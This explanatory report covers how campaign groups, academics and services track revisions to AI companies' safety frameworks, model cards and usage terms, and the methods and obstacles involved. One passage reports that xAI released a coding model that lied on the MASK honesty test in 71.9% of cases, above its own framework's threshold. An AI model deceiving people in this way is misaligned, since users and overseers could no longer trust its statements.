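# Independent tracking of AI companies' published policies, and the technical and legal barriers to it

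## What AI companies publish and why outsiders keep copies

Companies that build large AI models publish policies on which dangers they test for, reports on how particular models did in those tests, and rules for what customers may do with their products. They revise these documents often. Independent tracking means saving copies at intervals, comparing each copy with the last, and checking the differences against what the company announced. Campaign groups, academics, journalists and commercial services all do this work. In this report, "tracker" means any of them or the software they run.

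Most of the promises in these documents are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to some of them, so the exact wording matters more than it did a few years ago. Anyone running a tracker or judging its results needs to know what an outsider can prove about a company's changing promises, and what stands in the way. Trackers face technical barriers because many websites block automated visitors, and legal barriers because site owners often forbid the copying that tracking requires.

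### The documents

A safety framework is a company's standing document on how it tests for and responds to severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the signatories still without one in March 2025.

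The commitments are usually conditional. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It commits to testing for that capability and specifies what must follow if the model has it: stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), safeguards on release, or a halt. METR found safeguards on release in all twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve also provide for revision, so changing a framework does not in itself break a promise.

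Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most revised of the twelve companies' frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which set out to collect every public version of these frameworks, lists nine of Anthropic's, from 1.0 to 3.4. The largest rewrite came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped a promise in version 2.2 to pause training if a model reached a certain level of capability before the matching security was in place. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic thought some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, so it recast several as recommendations to the whole industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, a campaign group that logs such changes, argues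 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic had given up the core of the policy.

Whichever reading is right, the rewrite affects anyone who cites the older text. METR's December 2025 comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. A reader who checks that count against Anthropic's newest file is using a version five releases later than the one METR used.

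Zhu notes that regulators, auditors and the public consult these texts to learn what a developer has promised. Most frameworks are PDFs linked from a web page, sometimes with a version history. Besides its scaling policy, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's law and keeps on a separate portal for compliance documents. Both need tracking, because version 3.0 of the scaling policy dropped Anthropic's commitments on security audits, which remained only in the compliance framework.

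Model documentation, usually a model card or a longer system card, describes one model at a time. On its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its own practices, Anthropic commits to publishing a card or an addendum with each new model family, covering capabilities, known limitations, training and safety test results. Every three to six months, it also issues Risk Reports, in which it judges the overall risk and whether to continue developing and deploying its systems. Cards generally appear as PDFs or web pages. Developers that let anyone download a model tend to put the card in the code repository with the model's files, where the hosting service keeps a history of edits.

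Researchers and critics read the cards to judge whether a company kept to its framework, and the date of a card can matter as much as its contents. In an example Gallagher describes, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode on February 12, 2026. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model since its release, and that users had spent seven days with a system Google had not announced. Google may have a good answer to this, but the inference depends on knowing which documents were public on which day.

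Usage terms are the rules for people who use a product. They include the terms of service, which are the contract between the company and the user, as well as usage policies and privacy policies. Software developers, advertisers and political campaigns rely on them when making plans. They are nearly always ordinary web pages, and the company replaces the old text when it changes them.

Anthropic's usage policy is a recent example. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the version that took effect on 12 November 2026 forbids using Claude to build networks of fake sites meant to sway search results and AI answers. The same revision loosened other rules by lifting the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns and removing journalism from the list of high-risk uses. *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*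 (Southern, 2026) described the update on 9 October, so the new policy was public for nearly five weeks while the old one was still in force. A tracker that records only one date for the change will miss either when the new policy became public or when it took effect.

### What a saved copy adds

When a company edits a web page, visitors see the new wording, and the old wording survives only if someone kept a copy.

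In March 2025 The Midas Project reported on X that Anthropic had deleted commitments from its Transparency Hub. The commitments dated from July 2023, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others agreed to voluntary safety measures with the Biden administration. The deleted text included promises to share information across the industry on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Pledges on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery remained online. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the thread that "this isn't a change in substance", that the company still followed the White House commitments, and that it was working on a fix.

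Clark's reply did not dispute that the text had been removed, which is about as good a confirmation as an outside observer is likely to get. The disagreement was over what the deletion meant. The saved copy can establish that certain words disappeared between two dates, but it would take other evidence to show why they disappeared and whether anyone at the company then behaved differently.

Anthropic now keeps some of this history itself. Its Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, offers PDFs of archived content for each half-year since January 2025. Older Anthropic copies from 19 November 2024, before the deletion, and 28 August 2025, after it, are also online. A reader with only those two copies could at best date the edit to a nine-month span. If the company removed a passage and restored it within that span, neither copy would show the change.

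Trackers narrow such gaps by visiting more often. Each visit produces a capture, a dated copy of the page or file as the server delivered it, including menus and banners. A version is the document's text, without the menus and layout, as it stood over some period. A tracker that visits every night in June collects thirty captures but only one version if the company didn't change the document. A diff compares two texts and marks the additions and deletions.

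A record from the tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) pairs two versions of Meta's policy on labelling AI content, from 21 and 26 June 2026. It lists each version with a time, to the minute, and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the data. For practical purposes, the hash changes if even one letter of the data does. Anyone who later receives a file said to be one of these versions can recompute the hash and see whether it matches.

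Many of the changes that trackers record are trivial. On 23 June 2026, ConductAtlas logged a change to Meta's commercial terms, but it was only to the language menu at the top of the page, which now offered Persian, Arabic and Turkish. A more significant edit to the terms came in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard. Meta had posted new terms due to take effect on the 30th, and legal experts read one sentence as permission for Meta to train its AI on content from news publishers' sites. Meta removed the sentence on 17 October, two days after Nieman Lab reported this. Meta says the crawling terms applied only to its ads and business products. The sentence never came into force, and someone who first read the terms on 18 October would have had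 no reason to suspect it had existed.

People who track these policies have to separate material changes from the rest. A change is material if it alters what a commitment requires, who it binds, when it applies, or what consequences it carries. Software can find the edits, but deciding which are material takes judgement, and careful readers will sometimes disagree.

Two different texts can carry the same version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the label or address. Eight differed in small ways, such as the spelling of a contributor's surname. The ninth was Meta's safety framework, of which Zhu holds two different files, both labelled version 1.1. In the later one, dated 28 March 2025, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so it no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones.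 Meta had also reworded the trigger for withholding a model from release, replacing "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario". Two people who downloaded version 1.1 on different days could therefore accurately quote different wording.

### Why the company's own account does not settle the matter

Most companies publish a revision account, their own statement of what they changed, and reading it is quicker than comparing versions. The fullest form is a redline, a copy of the document with every textual change marked. Other companies publish a changelog, which lists changes item by item, or describe the revision in a blog post. Zhu's collection contains nineteen successive revisions with distinct version labels. Five came with a redline, all of them Anthropic's, six with an itemised list, and four with a narrative. The remaining four, all xAI's, came with no account.

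A company's account of its policy changes can be accurate and still tell the reader very little. When Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, one item in its changelog was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The earlier text had promised a discussion every six months of how the framework might need to improve, and the new text promised one at least every twelve. Microsoft disclosed that it had changed the interval, but readers need both texts to learn that it doubled. Companies don't mention other changes at all. A silent revision is a material change that the company's account does not identify. By Zhu's stricter measure, which also counts vague entries like Microsoft's, nearly two-thirds of material changes are silent revisions. The term implies nothing about motive, since whoever writes a changelog may list the changes they had in mind and overlook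 the rest.

Saved copies also let outsiders check a company's account of its changes. Anthropic's compliance framework contains an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal. The changelog may well be complete, though an outsider without saved copies cannot tell. Redlines have a milder form of the same weakness, because the company supplies both the markings and the old text. An independent copy of the old text lets someone else repeat the comparison.

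Auditors have a particular reason to keep earlier versions. Zhu argues that an auditor who measures a company only against its current text accepts every unnoticed change as part of the baseline. A company could then pass the audit by meeting a standard it had lowered the month before.

### What stands in the way

Saving one PDF by hand is easy, but checking dozens of pages every day takes a program that automatically requests pages from a web server, much as a browser does. Collecting pages or data this way is called scraping. Site owners have reasons to dislike it, including the load on their servers and the bulk copying of text to train AI models. Defences against large crawlers also block a tracker that requests only three pages a day.

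The mildest measure is robots.txt, a file in which a site owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and Anthropic states that its own crawler complies. A challenge page is harder to get past. The server sends it in place of the requested page to test whether the visitor is human. It can corrupt a tracker's records as well as block the visit, because a badly built tracker will save the challenge page and report that the company has deleted its entire policy.

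Many site owners use terms of service to forbid scraping, and a company can put that clause in the same document a tracker wants to save. Browsewrap terms are said to bind anyone who uses the site, while clickwrap terms bind users who have clicked to accept them. A tracker that reads public pages without an account may therefore be in a different legal position from one that registered and clicked to accept terms to reach a document behind a portal.

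## Who is tracking AI companies' policies

In June 2009 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, launched TOSBack, a site that recorded changes to other sites' terms of service. EFF (2009) named Facebook, Google and eBay among the sites covered and said that most web users don't read such policies. TOSBack tracked 44 documents at the time, highlighted the changes and offered a single feed for all of them, according to Willison in *TOSBack*. The project's second version keeps its copies in Git, a tool programmers use to record changes to files. It covers more than 888 policies, according to pde in *tosback2-data*.

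Since October 2020, the changes listed on TOSBack's site have come from Open Terms Archive, a free and open-source project that calls TOSBack its ancestor. It also imported TOSBack's older records into its largest collection, Contrib. The *contrib collection dataset* covers 382 service providers from 4 October 2012 to 9 February 2026, so the project seems not to have imported the records from TOSBack's first three years.

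Open Terms Archive is both software and a federation of collections, each with its own curators. Two of the collections cover generative AI. A French consumer association helped start the collection on services used in France, and a campaign for privacy in online dating maintains another. The European Commission has run its own installation of the software since December 2023.

### The two generative AI collections

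The law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, began the older collection on 26 September 2023 for a research project on how far generative AI services complied with draft laws. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI* shows that the clinic still ran it in September 2025, when it had 40 services and 122 documents. When the project ended, volunteers took over the collection and let anyone contribute. It now lists 48 services and 141 documents.

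The web page for Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection gives an "end tracking date" of 1 December 2025, but that date marks a change of server, not the collection's closure. The data file in which Open Terms Archive describes all its collections lists two tracking periods for this one. The first, on a server in London, ended on 1 December. The second began in Dublin the next day and has no end date. The separate Contrib collection made the same move about a week later, and its dataset continues into February 2026. The open-ended entry does not prove that *Generative AI Contrib* is still capturing policies, so anyone who wants to rely on it would need to check the date of the newest capture in its public repository.

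The other collection, the GenAI Governance Archive, began on 11 November 2025 and belongs to a team at the University of Bremen led by Christian Katzenbach. In November 2026 Open Terms Archive listed 56 documents from 12 services in it, or nearly five per service, against about three in the volunteer collection. Both collections check their pages twice a day. The Bremen team had already built an archive of social media rules that goes back to the platforms' founding years in the 2000s. The team also analyzes the documents it collects. Its briefings on Platform Governance Archive cover changes to Anthropic's privacy policy and a DeepSeek rule that makes developers responsible for their users' compliance.

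In November, Open Terms Archive reported that the Bremen collection's API had been available for all of the previous thirty days. That figure measures the server's uptime and doesn't show whether each document was captured. Both collections ask volunteers to "restore failing terms", so some listed documents are probably not being captured at any given time.

Both generative AI collections now work from servers inside the European Union, but companies can offer different terms in different countries. If an AI company changed only the terms it shows to Americans, the collections might not record it. Open Terms Archive has set up parallel collections for 23 very large platforms and search engines, with servers in the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but it has no parallel collections for AI services.

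### Archives of consumer terms at large

Harvard's Transparency Hub, which is unrelated to Anthropic's site of the same name, is much bigger. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026) at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center released it in March 2026 with over 20,000 terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines from over 300 companies. Software finds and downloads new texts, and an AI system checks the quality of each capture. The total is more than sixty documents per company, so it almost certainly includes successive versions of the same policy and should not be compared directly with the 56 documents in Bremen.

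Other archives do similar work. tldr lists 615 companies, 1,989 documents and 23,349 versions, the earliest from 1997. According to its home page, TOS Tracker has a dataset of more than 44,000 documents from every sector and checks the most important ones more often than the rest. A single programmer built ToS Watch. *Terms of Service Tracker*, by eric-mc2, describes a pipeline that fetches policy pages, computes the diffs and rates how significant they are.

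Commercial monitors sell a similar service to businesses that depend on AI suppliers. In October 2026 ConductAtlas listed 59 AI platforms, with 17 documents for OpenAI and eight for Anthropic. It labelled five of the platforms, including Google DeepMind, "monitoring pending". The company checks daily where it can. Anyone can read its archive for free, but alerts and side-by-side comparisons cost money, according to ConductAtlas' *Version History* for OpenAI's terms of use. That history starts on 7 March 2026, which limits its value for questions about earlier years.

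### Trackers of safety frameworks

The groups that follow safety frameworks are smaller and rely more on human readers. The Midas Project runs the AI Policy Watchtower, a dashboard where, according to Gallagher, the group logs both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Comparing versions of a policy is not enough to find a violation. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, with the framework's wording unchanged, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

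The Midas Project also built the Seoul Tracker, which follows the sixteen companies that made safety promises at the 2024 summit. The Midas Project (2025) reported that companies had fallen short of those promises. The tracker grades the quality of each company's policy and, where there is evidence, how well the company has carried it out. The Midas Project planned to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies, but readers can't tell from a grade alone which words changed.

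METR keeps a list of the frameworks themselves. In March 2025 it had one entry for each company, with dates of publication and last update. METR's *Published company policies* now also links to earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, and is the most convenient place to start looking for an old version. But METR dates the earlier versions only by month and organises them by version number, which leaves no obvious place for two different files with the same number, such as the two texts of Meta's version 1.1. Zhu's study remains the fullest collection of framework texts, though it is a research study rather than an ongoing service.

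The table sets the main trackers side by side. A dash means that the detail is not established.

| Tracker and operator | Documents | Companies | Start | Capture frequency | Open data | Funding | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOSBack, EFF | Usage terms: 44 in 2009, later over 888 | — | June 2009 | — | Yes | — | Has shown Open Terms Archive's data since October 2020 |
| Generative AI Contrib, volunteers and Open Terms Archive | 141 usage terms | 48 services | September 2023 | Twice a day | Yes | Open Terms Archive, donations | Moved server in December 2025; no end date |
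| GenAI Governance Archive, University of Bremen | 56 usage terms | 12 services | November 2025 | Twice a day | Yes | University hosts it | Running in November 2026 |
| Transparency Hub, Applied Social Media Lab | Over 20,000 usage terms and community guidelines | Over 300 | Released March 2026 | Automated; interval — | Public search site | Gift from Frank McCourt and the Project Liberty Institute | Public since March 2026 |
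| Watchtower and Seoul Tracker, The Midas Project | Safety frameworks, and whether companies keep to them | Major AI companies; 16 signatories | Seoul report February 2025; Watchtower — | — | Public dashboard | — | Watchtower active in 2026 |
| List of frameworks, METR | Safety frameworks | 12 in March 2025 | February 2025 | — | Links to the documents | — | Current to Anthropic's version 3.4 |
| ConductAtlas | Mostly usage terms | 59 AI platforms, 5 of them pending | March 2026 for OpenAI's terms | Daily where possible | Free to read; comparisons paid | Subscriptions | Running in October 2026 |

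### Which documents go unwatched

Usage terms are well covered. Several of these archives probably hold the terms of service and privacy policy of a company as large as OpenAI, so people who disagree about a clause's earlier wording have a fair chance of settling the question.

Safety frameworks are tracked far less closely. Watchtower and METR's list both depend on someone noticing a new document, and neither is known to offer the dated, twice-daily captures that Open Terms Archive makes of a chatbot's privacy policy. ConductAtlas describes itself as tracking safety frameworks, but the ten most recent changes in its AI feed in mid-October 2026 all concerned terms of service, usage policies or privacy policies. Those changes span only three weeks, and frameworks change less often than terms do, so the absence of frameworks may mean little. The pending entry for Google DeepMind, which publishes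 one of the main frameworks, is stronger evidence of a gap in coverage.

Model documentation is tracked even less. None of the trackers in the table focuses mainly on model cards or system cards. The Midas Project reads them when it investigates a particular release. For example, Gallagher cites page 29 of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet its own framework's standard. But a single close reading can't catch later edits the way weekly checks could. If a company deleted a paragraph from a card a month after release, the change could easily go unnoticed unless the card was in a code repository with its own history.

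dkalish42, in *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, a catalogue of such projects, reaches a similar verdict on voluntary commitments in general and calls them "poorly mapped".

Part of the explanation is that terms of service usually stay at one address, where a program can check them again, while companies often publish a new framework or system card as a new PDF. This makes the documents harder to track but does not rule out tracking them. In October 2025 Open Terms Archive and CheckFirst, a partner organisation, began a collection of the risk reports that European law requires of very large platforms. Every Sunday it checks 83 documents from 25 services for changes made after publication. None of the federation's existing collections is devoted to safety frameworks, although such a collection would be smaller, since METR counted only twelve companies with a framework.

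### What happens when a maintainer stops

Many of these projects depend on a few people or a single grant. AI Lab Watch, which tracked what the leading AI companies did to improve safety, stopped in September 2025. AlgorithmWatch had catalogued more than 160 sets of ethical guidelines for AI before its inventory went dormant in 2024, according to dkalish42.

When a tracking project ends, the damage depends largely on whether anyone else can take over its data and software. TOSBack's records from 2012 onwards are still in use because another project could import them, and the Sciences Po collection outlived its research project because volunteers could take over a working system. Terms of Service; Didn't Read, whose volunteers have rated companies' policies since 2011, had more difficulty because it kept its texts in a private database filled by a poorly maintained program. NLnet, a Dutch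 foundation that funds open internet technology, backed an effort to replace that program with Open Terms Archive's public datasets. Even a smooth handover leaves a gap in the records if captures stop in the meantime, although the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, may have copies.

Open Terms Archive is now the project whose failure would do the most harm. The French ambassador for digital affairs incubated it from January 2020 to January 2026, and it is looking for money to keep going. It has had grants from NLnet, including one that began in April 2025 to make the software less dependent on proprietary services. Public donations are too small to replace this support. By June 2026, the project's page on the donation site Open Collective showed about €4,000 raised, nearly all from one foundation, and about €900 left.

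The two generative AI collections are also less independent of each other than they look, because both use Open Terms Archive's software and its staff administer both collections' systems. If the money ran out, the volunteer collection would lose its host as well. Bremen has its own server and curators, so it would be more likely to continue.

A tracker can also stop running without any announcement. The old versions of a policy stay online but no new ones appear, which looks the same to a reader as a company leaving its policy unchanged. Before citing an archive as evidence that a policy did not change, a researcher needs to know when the tracker last successfully captured the document, not just when it last recorded a change.

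## How to capture pages and detect changes

On every visit, a tracker requests each page or file on its list, saves the response, extracts the text and compares it with the previous version. A person then checks any differences. A failure at any of these steps can look like a policy change or hide a real one, so the tracker also has to log what it does at each step.

The software behind both generative AI collections is a good example to follow because its documentation is public and detailed. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* describes the basic design. GESIS's *Technical Details* covers a smaller system from a German social science institute. That system monitors the pages where very large platforms list the data they offer to researchers under European law.

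### Listing documents and following their addresses

A tracker can find changes only in the documents on its list. To list the versions of each safety framework, Zhu started with the companies' framework pages and version histories, then went through announcement posts and finally the Internet Archive's records of past captures. Zhu used other trackers' lists for leads, but did not accept a version only because it appeared on one of them. Zhu also did not treat a gap in the numbering as evidence of a missing version, which is sensible because Anthropic went straight from version 1.0 of its policy to 2.0.

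Companies often spread the rules on one subject over many pages. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of privacy policies from companies that offer language models. For Anthropic, they also found 24 help articles, an addendum and two sets of additional terms about privacy. They browsed the companies' sites by hand, then used site maps, which list the pages under a web domain, and Google searches to find what they had missed. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, which needs its own entry on a tracker's list.

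In Open Terms Archive, each entry is a declaration, a short text file that names the service and gives the type of document, its address and a selector. The selector specifies which part of the page holds the terms, in notation that web designers use. Open Terms Archive's *Track your first terms* explains how to find it with a browser's inspection tool. The declaration for the project's own privacy policy uses the selector `.textcontent`, which picks out the body of the text and leaves out the menus. PDFs don't need a selector. A contributor can combine terms split over several pages into one document, using the settings described in Open Terms Archive's *Service declaration*.

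The document type comes from a standard list. One company's "Terms and Conditions" and another's "Terms of Use" both count as terms of service, so a researcher can compare them. Sometimes one document covers several products. For example, GitHub may use the same terms for its code hosting and for Copilot, its AI assistant. Open Terms Archive's *Declaring terms* advises contributors who want to follow Copilot to name Copilot in the declaration. If GitHub later writes separate terms for Copilot, they only need to change the address in the declaration.

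Addresses change too. OpenAI moved its privacy policy from a directory for its API to a general directory of policies, and Tao and colleagues had to consult the site map to find where the older copies had been. A tracker can easily notice such a move if the old address returns an error, but not if the old address still works. If a company publishes a new framework as a new PDF and leaves the old PDF in place, a tracker that checks only the old one could miss the new one for years. The remedy is to also track the page that links to the PDF. GESIS's system does something similar by comparing the links on each page with those in the last good capture, ignoring links that differ only in a language setting, a tracking code or a final slash.

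Declarations therefore need upkeep. Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* lists three problems that occur without it: the software can't reach the document, can't extract any terms from it, or records versions full of irrelevant changes. After correcting a declaration, a maintainer can keep the old one in a history file, with the time of the last capture it worked for. If the software has to rebuild old versions, it can then apply the right selector to each period.

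### Fetching the page and keeping the raw file

Open Terms Archive's software checks every document at 00:30 and 12:30 by default, according to its *Configuration options*. It begins with a plain request, which returns the file as the server sends it. On many sites that file consists mostly of scripts, and the text appears only after a browser has run them. The software then needs a headless browser, which runs without a window. Headless browsers are slower, so the software switches to one only when the plain request fails, unless the declaration specifies one from the start. The software allows thirty seconds for the page to load and ten for the selected part to appear.

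Some failures are brief, so a tracker can try again. Open Terms Archive added automatic retries in May 2025 for failures that seemed temporary, and extended them in January 2026 to pages that took too long to load, according to its *Changelog*. Tao and colleagues retried up to three times, five seconds apart. A tracker shouldn't retry indefinitely, because each request adds load to a server that may already be in trouble. eric-mc2's tracker takes its copies from the Internet Archive and limits how fast it requests them. After a serious error, it stops making requests until it receives an all-clear.

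The tracker should save each file exactly as it arrived, along with the response code, the time and the location of the tracker's server. The response code is a three-digit number sent with every reply. A 200 means success, 403 a refusal, 404 that nothing exists at the address, and 503 that the server is unavailable. Without the code, nobody can tell later whether an empty capture came from a deleted page or an overloaded server. Even a 200 is weak evidence of a successful capture, since some sites send it with an error or challenge page. The location matters because companies show different terms in different countries.

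Open Terms Archive's *How to create collection repositories* describes separate stores for the declarations, the raw captures (which the project calls snapshots) and the cleaned versions. Storing the snapshots separately lets maintainers repair extraction errors. If a selector has been cutting off the last clause of a policy for six months, a maintainer can correct the declaration and extract the text again from the snapshots. An archive that kept only the cleaned text would have lost the clause. Software faults can also cause errors. In November 2025 the developers fixed one that had produced incorrect versions when someone added a new page to a combined document.

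An optional fourth store holds the results of each tracking run, including the failures. A researcher needs this record before citing the archive as evidence that a policy stayed the same. It must be in Git, because Git's history makes later tampering evident. The software does not publish these results unless the operator changes a setting, so a reader may have to ask for them.

### Hashes, text and diffs

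Zhu and GESIS both compute their hashes with SHA-256, a standard method that turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The hashes of Meta's two files labelled version 1.1 begin with 9fa301d and 8f88ef3. Two people who disagree about the wording of version 1.1 can compare hashes to check in seconds whether they have the same file.

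A tracker should hash both the raw file and the extracted text. A change in the raw hash is a good sign that someone has replaced a PDF, because the file normally stays identical until then. The raw hash is often useless for a web page, because the server may insert a new code into the page on every visit, but the hash of the extracted text changes only when that text does.

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not who published the file, because a forged policy can be hashed too. The date of the hash is only as reliable as the record that contains it, which is one reason to have a second copy at the Internet Archive. GESIS adds each hash to an append-only log and saves the log in Git after every run.

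Open Terms Archive's software extracts a version from a snapshot by selecting the part of the page with the terms, removing leftovers such as ads, and filtering out details that change often but don't affect the terms. It records a new version only if the result differs from the previous one. Each version's file name gives the time to the second, so readers can sort the files chronologically without opening them.

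An ordinary diff program then marks the added and deleted text. To count edits, Tao and colleagues compared the versions sentence by sentence. Their program discarded every sentence that appeared in both versions and paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new sentence not yet paired. If the pair scored above 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the program labelled it a modification. Otherwise it labelled the old sentence a deletion. It counted any leftover new sentences as additions. The method found 3,463 edits. Two of the researchers sorted them by subject and agreed on 92.8%, though the job was easier because most of the edits were additions that came in groups.

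The similarity score is useful for pairing sentences but indicates little about how much a change matters. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. The two sentences would have scored about 0.9, so a tracker that set aside high-scoring pairs as minor rewording would have missed a material change.

A person therefore has to read the diffs. At GESIS, a member of the project team reviews every detected change and can confirm the software's classification, correct it, or mark the capture as a bad fetch. The public dashboard shows only reviewed changes. This delays publication, but it should keep the dashboard from showing a saved error page as a deleted policy.

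### How often to visit

Suppose that a tracker captures a document every T days and that one version of it stays online for d days. The company does not plan its edits around the tracker's schedule, so the wait between the version's appearance and the next capture is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. When d is shorter than T, the tracker catches the version only if the wait is less than d, which has probability d/T. So it misses the version with probability

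1 − d/T.

When a version stays up for a time d that is at least the capture interval T, at least one capture must record it. The delay before a lasting change is first captured ranges from zero to T and averages T/2. A weekly tracker will be three and a half days late on average, and a twice-daily tracker six hours late. The interval also limits how precisely anyone can date the change, since the records show only that it happened between two captures.

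xAI's safety framework of 20 August 2025 shows how much the interval can matter. Zhu's collection includes a changed file, under the same label, from 22 August. If the first text lasted two days, a weekly tracker would have missed it with probability 1 − 2/7, or 5/7, which is about 71%. A daily tracker would have had two chances to capture it, and a twice-daily tracker four. Zhu obtained the first file from the Internet Archive and the changed one from xAI.

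These figures assume that every fetch works. If each one fails with probability 0.3, independently of the others, a twice-daily tracker misses the first text only when all four fetches fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or less than 1%. A daily tracker has a 9% chance of missing the text. A weekly tracker's chance rises to 80%, because even a well-timed visit may fail.

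The figure of 0.0081 is too low, because failures tend to cluster. A site usually refuses an automated visitor because of something that doesn't change between visits, such as its network address or the kind of browser it appears to be, so a tracker blocked at noon will probably still be blocked at midnight. Suppose the site blocks the tracker for 30% of the year, in spells lasting several weeks, and every other fetch succeeds. The overall failure rate is still 0.3, but the chance that all four fetches fail is also about 0.3, or 37 times the earlier figure. Even if blocks caused only half of the failures and the rest were independent, the chance would be about 0.15.

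Retrying from the same server does little to get past this kind of block. Alerting someone after two or three failures in a row would help more, because that person can open the page and save it by hand. The log of failures also helps, because it shows whether they were scattered or clustered.

### Files replaced under the same label

Frequent visits help little if the tracker checks only the version number, because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its label or address. The table lists Zhu's nine examples, including one from Magic, which develops AI for programming.

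| Framework and label | Date of changed file | What differed | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, 1.0 | 20 July 2024 | Baseline test scores behind a trigger for further measures | No |
| Anthropic, 2.0 | 1 November 2024 | A link added to the changelog | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | 13 February 2025 | The spelling of a contributor's surname | No |
| Microsoft, 1 | 26 February 2025 | Broken words repaired | No |
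| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | 28 March 2025 | A page added to record a corrected link | No |
| Meta, 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | Which models the framework covers; when Meta will withhold a model; lesser edits | Yes, the first two |
| Anthropic, 2.1 | 2 April 2025 | A line missing from the table of contents | No |
| OpenAI, 2 | 11 June 2025 | Punctuation, and a passage that the earlier PDF contained twice | No |
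| xAI, 20 August 2025 | 22 August 2025 | "AISI" removed from a list of organisations | No |

All nine changed files have different hashes from the files they replaced, so a comparison of hashes would have found every one.

Meta's file contains the only two material differences, the narrower scope and the reworded trigger for withholding a model. Both appeared among routine edits, including a switch to American spelling, so someone skimming the diff could easily have mistaken the whole revision for a copyedit. Meta also changed "i.e." to "e.g." in the definition of a catastrophic outcome, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu did not count this change as material, but a careful reader might.

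The xAI edit is another borderline case. The original file listed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, among the organisations with which xAI had identified topics for its biological-weapons filter, and the changed file omitted it. The sentence describes past work, so removing the name changes no promise, but a reader would need both files to tell whether a government institute had helped with the filter.

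If the dates in the table are close to the dates of replacement, seven of the nine earlier files stayed online for at least a week, so a weekly tracker would have caught them. The exceptions are xAI's file and Anthropic's version 2.1, whose two files are dated 1 and 2 April. A tracker that visited every thirty days would have had a 40% chance of missing Microsoft's first file, which lasted about eighteen days. There may have been more than nine earlier files, because the collection could not include a file that was replaced before anyone saved a copy.

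### False alarms

Much of what a diff picks up has nothing to do with the policy. Open Terms Archive gives four examples. Reddit's page had a drop-down list of its other policies above the user agreement, so adding a policy to the list would have looked like an edit to the agreement. Twitter's terms contained a hidden paragraph, "goglobalwithtwitterbanner", which appeared in the extracted text. Invisible links in another document threw off the numbering, so that clauses 1 and 2 came out as 2 and 5. Facebook's links contained a code that changed frequently. Contributors handle the Facebook links by writing a filter, and the other three problems by specifying which parts of the page to remove.

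A tracker can safely ignore relative dates such as "updated three days ago", which change every day, but it should keep a policy's effective date, because a change in it can have legal consequences. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of AI services that offer romantic companionship, found that the terms for xAI's chatbot Grok treat a new "Effective Date" at the top of the document as sufficient notice to global users. A tracker that filtered out every date would miss the only notice those users received.

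Text extracted from PDFs can contain errors because PDFs store text in positioned fragments, and a program has to guess how to put them together. When Zhu extracted the text of Microsoft's first framework, "low or" came out as "lor" and "threshold" as "thresh". Microsoft's replacement file fixed this, so a diff would have shown edits to important words in a safety framework, although Microsoft had changed none of its commitments. In the extracted text of Anthropic's version 2.2, some words run together and a footnote number is stuck to the start of the next sentence. Anyone who sees a surprising edit in a PDF's extracted text should check the displayed page before reporting it.

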